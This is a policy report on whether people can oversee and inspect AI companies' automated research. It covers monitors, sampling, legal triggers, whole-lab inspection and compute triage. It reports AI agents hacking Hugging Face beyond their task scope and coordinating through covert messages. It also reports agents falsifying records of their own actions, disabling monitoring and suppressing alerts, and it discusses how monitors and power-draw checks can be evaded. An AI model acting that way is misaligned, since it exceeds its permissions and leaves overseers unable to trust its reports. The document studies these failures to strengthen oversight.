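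Overseers also need to know how capable a new system is, but the available tests are becoming too easy to show this. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could do, and METR could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to tell them apart.

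Writing harder tests takes time and money, and testers are short of both. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and rising compute costs are making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models. More access also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand what they find. After METR's long review of Anthropic's internal records, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

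A weaker overseer can sometimes check a stronger system's work. A simple program can verify a formal proof that no person could have found, and anyone can time a program that is supposed to run faster. The ability gap is most serious when no such test exists. For example, Kirgis and colleagues relied on experts who had already worked on the same questions to grade their agents' open-ended research.

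People seem able to oversee AI models for now. Jordan Taylor of AISI, in a personal comment, called current oversight "pretty decent" and said that people can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, for instance by monitoring the reasoning the models write down. But Taylor thinks overseers may be playing on "easy-mode", because models will get better at evading oversight and take on tasks that are harder for people to understand. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

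### Lost expertise and flawed successors

Automation could also make overseers less capable. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems. Researchers learn when to distrust a result partly by running experiments that go wrong. If agents run all the experiments, new staff may never acquire that judgement, and experienced staff may lose it.

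Chan and colleagues give no data on how quickly this would happen. It would probably matter less in a sudden explosion than in a decade of gradual automation, because experienced researchers wouldn't lose their skills in a few months. Over a decade, it could leave a company's researchers unable to continue the work themselves if the company had to withdraw its agents.

A flawed AI system that helps build its successor could also pass on its flaws, so replacing it might not remove them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a model with the wrong goals could do this deliberately. It might put harmful material into the training data it generates, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour when evaluating other models.

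A flaw could also pass from one model to the next by accident. Suppose a company uses one model to grade the answers that train the next, and the grader scores confident answers slightly higher than accurate ones. The new model will tend to be overconfident, and it may become the grader for the model after it. Withdrawing the original grader wouldn't fix the later models, so investigators would have to trace and recheck everything it had influenced.

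Clymer and colleagues developed these scenarios from a two-day workshop with 20 experts. The scenarios describe ways AI systems might cause harm, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The accidental version needs fewer assumptions, because an ordinary grading mistake is enough to start it.

### The July incident

The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates some of these problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. On 8 July, OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The test's designers hadn't realised that some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

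Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, even though agents recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test was scored.

The agents acted much faster than people could investigate them. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. The attack began on 11 July, and activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended then, so the timeline isn't evidence that people could have halted the attack in time. The outside investigators began work at OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days there, and published their findings on 26 August. With about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, they had to leave much of the analysis to what they called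 "often-unreliable AI agents".

The incident is weaker evidence of an ability gap. The agents badly misjudged their situation and put much effort into evading a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. Investigators could also reconstruct much of what the agents had done from their messages and written reasoning. But the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Agents that were better at falsifying records would leave investigators with less evidence.

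In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators says that, in their view, the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The incident does at least show that large groups of agents can pursue a shared goal their developer never gave them, and that the ordinary records of a test may be too large for people to read afterwards.

### Using AI to oversee AI

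Companies can respond to the speed gap by having AI systems do the checking, much as the head of a company with 200,000 employees relies on them to check one another's work. An AI monitor works as fast as the agents it watches, and the company can run more monitors as it runs more agents. Using one frontier agent to review another's actions and written reasoning is already typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have been impractical without Claude. Chan and colleagues add that AI could also speed up safety research, and that in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, defences might keep pace with threats.

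It is hard to know whether to trust an AI monitor. Developers may feel safest with an older, less capable model, but Makins and colleagues found that a weak monitor misses most attacks. A stronger monitor catches more, but it may have the same flaws as the system it monitors, especially if both are copies of one model. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved challenge. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

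One proposal is to build trust in stages. People check a model they can understand, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the most capable system. Every stage has to work, so if each of ten stages worked 95% of the time and their failures were independent, the whole chain would work only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated success rates between 9% and 52% for chains of this kind. Anthropic's automated researchers have since done much better on the related problem of weak models supervising strong ones, though not yet at production scale.

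People can test a monitor without reading everything it reads by planting known faults and counting how many it reports. This works well for familiar faults and for monitors that behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Even with these weaknesses, AI monitors are a strong answer to the speed gap, and no company could oversee millions of automated researchers without them. They only partly answer the ability gap, because people still have to establish that the monitors are honest and competent. Judging a few monitors should be much easier than judging the work of millions of researchers, but it is hard if the monitors are more capable than the people judging them.

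### Checking a sample

Overseers of AI research can detect a model's recurring faults by checking a small random sample of its work, much as financial auditors check a sample of invoices. Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of the work and always recognise a particular fault when they see it. If the fault appears in 300 pieces of work, they have about a 95% chance of finding it.

Reviewing a random sample of AI work is a poor way to detect rare events. If reviewers check 1% of the work, a fault that appears only once has a 1% chance of being in the sample, and a single event may do serious harm if it is the theft of a model or the corruption of a major training run. Sampling is even less effective when the reviewers are less capable than the AI systems they oversee. If they recognise a fault only one time in ten, it has to appear in about 3,000 pieces of work, instead of about 300, for them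 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Random sampling also treats each piece of work separately. Makins and colleagues found that as more agents cooperated in an attack, monitors that watched each agent individually became less likely to catch any of them. Reviewers can do better by concentrating on the most consequential work and examining connected activity together. Anthropic's two-stage search similarly narrowed 481 million transcripts to the 2% that showed signs of internet access. But a targeted search can miss evidence if reviewers choose the wrong place to look, and Anthropic's first targeted search missed the transcripts that contained the January break-in.

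### Low risk today

Official assessments of current models are fairly reassuring. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to "low", from "very low" in its previous report. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. METR's reviewers agreed with the rating, but their reasons wouldn't justify much confidence about later models.

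Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

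The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. But their reasoning matters for oversight. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance doesn't extend to a more capable replacement.

Anthropic's own case has a similar weakness. It rests partly on the claim that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That claim is reasonable while each model resembles the last and the company has months to observe each one, but less reasonable if automated research produces larger changes in less time. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

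METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So the low risk rating doesn't show that automated research is still at an early stage.

### Stopping between generations

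People may not need to keep up with the process if they can stop it. After each large training run, the company has to decide whether to put the new model to work. Staff could test the model then, without having followed every experiment that led to it, and keep the old one if they weren't satisfied. They could also cut off a model's access to chips without understanding how it works.

This is the best objection to the conclusion that people couldn't intervene, but it depends on three conditions. First, the generations have to be distinct, though companies can also improve a model continuously through post-training. Second, the check has to come before the model starts working inside the company, because a model can do damage before release, as the July incident showed. Government testing has not always come that early. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the US and UK institutes assessed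 models only before external deployment. Third, people have to keep control of the chips the model runs on. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developers' infrastructure, where switching off a company's cluster would not stop them.

People also need to know when to stop a project. A company under competitive pressure is unlikely to halt a promising one without evidence of a problem, and that evidence may take months to gather. One solution is to stop by default and require evidence of safety before work resumes. That would remove the need to detect every problem in time, but it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and someone would still have to judge the evidence.

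The third premise, that people must keep up with the research and understand it to oversee it, is therefore the weakest. People do need this to find particular faults themselves, but they can control a process they only partly understand if they can slow it down, test what it produces and refuse to continue. A speed gap therefore doesn't have to end in a loss of control, though if systems became capable enough to deceive their testers, people might never see a reason to stop. The speed premise is much stronger, since people already rely on AI to search records too large for them to read. The ability premise is a forecast, and depends on how far and how fast automated research improves the models.

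## Getting inspectors in: triggers, legal powers and access

People can stop a company's automated research only if someone outside the company knows what it is doing. Inspectors could find this out, but a government would first have to decide when restrictions begin, give inspectors a legal right to enter, and decide which records they may see.

### When restrictions would begin

The AI Frontiers proposal would apply restrictions from the day governments adopt them, however much of the research AI systems were doing by then. According to the proposal, a political shock might prompt governments to act. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also starts from a standing ban, an international agreement that halts frontier research until countries can pursue it safely. Companies could keep running their existing models. Like stopping by default between generations of models,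 a standing ban doesn't depend on anyone noticing danger in time, but it is the most expensive option.

With a threshold, inspectors would leave companies alone until automation reached a set level. Companies already have thresholds in their own safety policies, but these measure different things. Anthropic's concerns the pace of progress, while OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement concerns how much a model helps. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a model reaches that level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A company could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the other. Even a single threshold is hard to apply, and Anthropic and Cotra disagreed about whether the company had already crossed its own.

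In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed an "if-then" version of pacing. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into serving customers, building new applications or making automated research safer. AI progress under this proposal could still be much faster than it is today.

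This makes the burden of restrictions depend on the level of danger, unlike a standing ban. But IFP leaves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to set the thresholds, and crossing one would only lead officials to consider moving resources. During an intelligence explosion, software quality might double every few weeks, so it could double several times while officials deliberated.

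There is a good case for starting inspections before restrictions. If inspectors arrive only after a company crosses a threshold, the company itself has to report crossing it. Periodic reports may also come too late. If Anthropic's share of lightly supervised AI work grew at a constant monthly rate as it rose from 1% to 26%, one quarterly report could have shown less than 4% and the next 26%. It would make more sense to have inspectors in place permanently and start restrictions when their own measurements show that the company has crossed the threshold.

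### What inspectors could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of automation and its effects. They advise using several together because any single one can be misleading. They also warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

One indicator of automation is the share of research spending that goes on compute instead of people. It should rise as AI systems replace staff, but it can also rise without any more automation. A company that spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a compute share of 80%. If it spends another $10 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 90%. The company could also hide automation by recording its agents' compute as a product cost. Inspectors would learn more from the split between internal inference and inference for customers, though the company would still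 decide how to label each use.

Software could also track how researchers spend their time, using AI to classify what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to instructing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. Later on, a fall in reviewing time would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that agents need less checking or that the company has stopped checking them. A company that wanted to look less automated could also have staff keep a code editor open while agents did the work.

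Incidents in which AI systems sabotage research or evade monitoring would be better treated as reasons to investigate than as triggers for restrictions. The number of incidents would be a particularly bad trigger because it can rise when models behave worse or when the company looks harder. Under a rule that restricted any company with more than three incidents, Anthropic would have been restricted for finding its fourth break-in, while a company that never looked would have avoided restrictions.

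The pace of efficiency gains comes closest to measuring an intelligence explosion. Testers compare the compute a company needs to reach a benchmark score this year with what it needed for the same score last year. Scale can distort this measure, as it can estimates of r. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small experiment and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times as much compute. A company that had only bought more chips could therefore seem to have made a research breakthrough. A company could also game the test by leaving its best methods out of the model it submits.

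Results from different benchmarks can conflict on whether progress has sped up. In August, IFP noted that Anthropic's own results put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Three months later, METR's review found a speed-up at Anthropic.

Most of these indicators also lag behind events, and they may change little when progress accelerates. If AI systems do 95% of research tasks but progress is still limited by how quickly people choose the direction of the research, the indicators will look alarming even though progress is normal. If AI then takes over the remaining 5%, progress may accelerate dramatically while the indicators barely move. Inspectors therefore can't rely on a threshold based on the share of automated work unless they also know which tasks are holding progress back.

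### What current law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large AI developers to report on their internal use of models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that these rules are nearly identical in the two laws. A developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company. The laws differ more in how they help regulators find out what developers are doing internally.

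| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Confidential summary each quarter | Confidential summary each quarter |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | No |
| Independent verification | No | No |

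Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when testing a model becomes regulated use. A company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose, so it could retrain a model a little every day and never consider any single change significant. Because the quarterly reports are summaries, regulators have to accept the company's description of its own systems.

According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in at Hugging Face. The laws' definitions are part of the reason. New York's rules cover a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into computers.

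New York is still building the means to enforce its law. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration in November, and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), which is little to a company that spends billions on chips. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027.

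Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, and Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the question open. Kwon and Casper lean towards yes, because the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption shouldn't cover using AI to develop commercial models. Even on their reading, a company must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The EU's code of practice asks companies to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but again the company judges what is material.

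Congress is considering stronger reporting rules. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to a legal trigger based on automated research. According to IFP, it would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require regular confidential reports on internal use and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours.

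Kwon and Casper point out that regulators often need to know an internal system exists before they can demand information about it, but may need that information to learn that it exists. More reporting doesn't solve this problem, but an inspector who works inside the company can find the system without waiting for a report. Inspectors would need new powers to enter without notice, question staff and copy records, backed by penalties for obstruction.

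The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for such powers. It lets inspectors visit any facility in a member country at short notice, and the country can't refuse. According to Scher, nobody has ever used this power, so passing an inspection law would not guarantee inspections.

Governments can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging a public nuisance and deceptive promises about safety (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices. Litigation can expose internal documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

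### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors would work alongside staff in an AI company's offices and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing (compute telemetry). AI agents would search this material for possible violations, and inspectors would follow up on what the agents found. AI Frontiers would let inspectors use the company's own agents for the search, which seems unwise because the inspectors are also checking those agents' conduct.

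The main strength of the design is that inspectors can compare different kinds of evidence. If the compute records show a large job labelled as a safety test, an inspector can read its code and the team's messages planning it, and talk to the engineer who submitted it. Keeping the code, the messages and the engineer's account consistent with a false label is much harder than mislabelling the job.

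Inspectors with read-only access also can't stop a job themselves. Someone else would need the legal authority to stop it, and would have to be available at any hour if the job could do serious harm overnight.

Companies could accept lighter audits much sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

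| Level | What auditors get | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months with one system, some documents and interviews | Undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of access to internal documents, sampled logs, compute records and staff | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
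| 3 | Years of access to every system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Whole-lab inspection would give inspectors about as much access as level 3, and some of the physical access of level 4. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that neither level was feasible yet. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. But AI Frontiers argues that inspection needs no new technology. Both can be right, because a company could open its systems to inspectors now, but confirming that the inspectors were seeing everything would take longer.

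A level 1 audit would do little to enforce limits on automated research, because auditors mostly take the company's word for what it is running. A level 2 audit would catch carelessness and gaps between policy and practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at this level could also train future permanent inspectors.

### Lessons from nuclear plants and banks

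The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest the commission as a model for AI, along with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones.

Resident nuclear inspectors and on-site bank examiners have both missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were at the plant. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made by its London office, even though dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. Inspectors on site still have to know where to look, and they often depend on the company to tell them.

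An AI company may be harder to inspect than a reactor. A reactor's design changes slowly, so an inspector can learn what normal operation looks like. AI researchers keep changing their methods, so an inspector who left the field two years ago might not recognise an important new method.

Few people could do an inspector's job well. Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, and the companies already employ many of them. IFP wants CAISI to have 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year, and to place some of its staff inside companies. If CAISI sent half of them to the seven leading US developers that IFP lists, each company would get about 13 inspectors, who would have to follow the work of hundreds or thousands of researchers and many more AI agents.

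Such a small field also makes independence difficult. An inspector who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to be lenient. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. At the higher levels of assurance, they also want someone other than the company to pay the auditors. These rules would make inspectors more trustworthy but harder to recruit, because many researchers would hesitate to take a job that kept them out of the industry afterwards.

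Honest inspectors can also lose their independence gradually. After years in the same office, they may rely on the company's staff to explain new work and come to share the staff's view of which risks matter. Moving inspectors between companies limits this, but it loses knowledge that took a long time to acquire, and companies may worry about the information inspectors take with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body that receives the full, unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. Experienced inspectors could then stay in place while that body checked their judgement.

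### Who vouches for the logs

AI Frontiers argues that inspection would be easy because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs, so inspectors would need little more than permission to read these records.

Inspectors would then have a huge number of records but could not be sure they were complete. Companies keep logs mainly to fix faults, control costs and train models, none of which requires a full history. Anthropic overlooked a whole set of transcripts when it searched for break-ins by its own models. AI systems can also interfere with the record. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Even an honest company might therefore give inspectors an incomplete log without knowing it.

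Inspectors could check for missing jobs by comparing the chip-hours logged with the chip-hours available. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logged jobs add up to only 68 million, the missing 4 million are equivalent to about 5,600 chips running all month. Repairs and idle time might explain the gap, and electricity records could help show whether they do. Even if the totals match, a company may have described some jobs falsely.

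Employees could also vouch for the records. Scher suggests that five or more people from different divisions regularly sign statements that the company is doing no forbidden research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly makes American executives certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers such statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat.

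Whistleblowers may be more useful, especially if the government pays them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. California's AI law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who maintains the job records might not qualify, even though that engineer is the person most likely to notice missing records.

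Stronger guarantees would need logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and hardware that can prove what it has run. Inspectors could begin without these, as AI Frontiers proposes, and would probably catch careless companies and those that cheat clumsily. But they couldn't show that a determined company had hidden nothing.

### Trade secrets and staff privacy

Inspectors with full access to a company's records could leak them, and some of the records they would need most are among those companies guard most closely. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for initial training, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues.

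AI Frontiers replies that these secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's Slack, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack into the company's systems. Much of this is true. Scher also notes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, which makes it hard to protect.

Still, a rival who learns of one discovery months later gains much less than one who can see all the code live. Inspectors' accounts would also give spies another way in, and the objection is stronger if the inspectors come from a rival country. Leaks could also undermine the restrictions. If a discovery makes powerful AI cheaper to train, inspectors have to watch every additional developer who learns of it.

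Some of this risk is avoidable. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Scher proposes an AI reviewer that reports only what is relevant to compliance, for example that some code contains a new training algorithm, without revealing how it works. Inspectors would then have to verify that the AI had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

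Once a report leaves the company, regulators have to protect it too. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York has also exempted its incident reports from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny. The exemption protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the public to judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

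Employees have their own reasons to object. Someone who lets an employer record their screen has not agreed to let a government read it, and work messages can include medical details, complaints about managers and political opinions. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by searching messages automatically and reading only the flagged ones, but people with something to hide would soon talk elsewhere. To prevent this, Scher proposes secure workplaces where researchers can't bring personal devices, which would heavily burden thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

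Monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, and agents usually leave a more detailed record of their work. As agents take over more of the research, inspectors could rely more on those records and less on employees' private conversations. Inspectors would still need to see the instructions that people gave the agents.

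## Sorting computing jobs by size

Even inspectors who can read all of a company's records won't have time to audit every job. One faulty upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, which gives some idea of how many a frontier company runs. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those jobs serve capabilities research.

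Triage can work because a few jobs usually use most of the compute. In two Shanghai AI Lab clusters in 2023, pretraining (the initial training of a model) made up 0.9% and 3.2% of jobs but used 69.5% and 94.0% of the chip time, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a cluster used for a single language-model project. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes another cluster where users requested only one chip for 95% of jobs, while the few larger jobs took a disproportionate share of the time.

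### The procedure

AI Frontiers doesn't say how triage would work in practice. Inspectors could do it in five steps:

1. Obtain the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips.
2. Compare them with the number of chips and the power the chips draw, to see whether any work is missing.
3. Group related jobs into projects.
4. Rank the projects by the chip-hours they used.
5. Audit the largest projects and a random sample of the rest.

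| Record | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Who submitted a job, when it ran and how many chips it reserved | What the chips did, and any work that bypassed the scheduler |
| Chip inventory | How many chip-hours the cluster could supply | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Power readings | Roughly how hard the chips were working | How many operations they performed, and why |
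| Job names and project codes | Which jobs staff say belong together | The real purpose of a job with a false name |
| Code, data and starting models | Which jobs build on the same work | Links between jobs that use altered copies |

A scheduler log records the chips each job reserves, but the job may barely use them. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) examined Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, and found that average chip utilisation was no higher than about 48% for any job size. The smallest jobs often left some of their reserved chips unused. Ranking jobs by reserved chip-hours can therefore exaggerate a job's size, and a second, undeclared job could use the spare capacity on the same chips.

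Inspectors should also keep cancelled jobs in the ranking. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs that users cancelled took up most of the chip time, while failed jobs took only 0.3%. Researchers have good reason to stop an experiment early once they see that it has worked or never will, so a cancelled job may have produced a useful result.

Power readings are a weak check on the total amount of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work power readings might not rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could do at full speed on its declared task. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use simpler number formats, which the chip processes faster and with less energy. A schedule they designed to evade detection hid at least 41%.

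The limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work. If that result held for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the meter could still miss as much work as 5,900 chips can do.

Grouping jobs is easier when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) found batches of repeated single-chip training jobs on a Canadian research cluster by looking for jobs submitted close together with similar names, which often differed only in a setting such as the learning rate. Of 11 heavy users interviewed, seven said such jobs made up more than half of their submissions. Inspectors dealing with a company that might cheat would need links harder to disguise than names, such as shared code, shared data or the same agent submitting the jobs.

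Inspectors would conduct most audits after a job had finished. In the Shanghai clusters, fewer than 5% of jobs ran for more than a day. Inspectors might catch a long training run in time to have someone stop it, but they would usually learn about a small experiment only after it had ended.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose the declared cluster again has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours a month. Inspectors audit jobs from largest to smallest until they have covered 99% of this compute. The remaining 1% is 720,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running all month. That is enough to run 125 eight-chip experiments at a time, or 3,750 a month if each lasts a day.

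The unaudited 1% could support a lot of research. When Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new post-training method, it gave each 3,000 chip-hours. That 1% would be enough for 240 attempts of that size every month.

Reaching 99% would also be difficult. Inspectors who audited only the pretraining jobs would leave between 6,000 and 30,500 chips unexamined if the cluster's compute were distributed as in Shanghai. A frontier company may spread its compute even more widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

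The random sample is meant to catch projects too small to reach the top of the ranking. If inspectors sample a share p of the remaining jobs and recognise forbidden research with probability q when they see it, their chance of catching a project that runs n jobs is 1 − (1 − pq)^n. The table uses q = 1.

| Share of jobs sampled | Project with 10 jobs | Project with 50 jobs | Project with 200 jobs |
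|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

A cheat who splits a project into many small jobs therefore gives inspectors more chances to pick one, though each job ranks lower. Inspectors lose much of this advantage if they often fail to recognise forbidden jobs. If they recognise only one in five, the figures in the table's 5% row drop to those in the 1% row.

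Sampling also takes a lot of staff time. A 5% sample of 3,750 day-long experiments is about 188 audits a month. If each audit took one working day, a team of 13 inspectors would spend more than two thirds of its month on them, before looking at any of the large projects. If the same compute were split into one-hour jobs on single chips, there would be 720,000 jobs, and a 5% sample would contain 36,000. AI reviewers would have to read most of those first, and any forbidden job they failed to recognise would probably never reach a person.

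### How much compute a new idea needs

The unaudited 1% matters because many important ideas in AI came from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the hardware where the paper gave enough information.

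About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, and about half needed less total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which Scher puts at around 10^21 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, eight H100s take about three and a half days to perform 10^21 FLOP. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used an estimated 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the same eight chips would perform in three and a half hours. At the same 40% rate, the unaudited 1% of the example cluster supplies about 10^24 FLOP a month, enough for 1,000 projects of 10^21 FLOP each.

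But Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the published papers. This leaves out failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and much of the later testing in larger models. Barnett also started from innovations that had already succeeded. Someone with 100 promising ideas, of which one will work, has to spend compute testing the other 99 as well. On the other hand, the researchers who ran the published experiments had little reason to save compute, and might have managed with less.

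The sample also excludes post-training and any methods that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. It may include too many of the developers' own inventions, since DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3.

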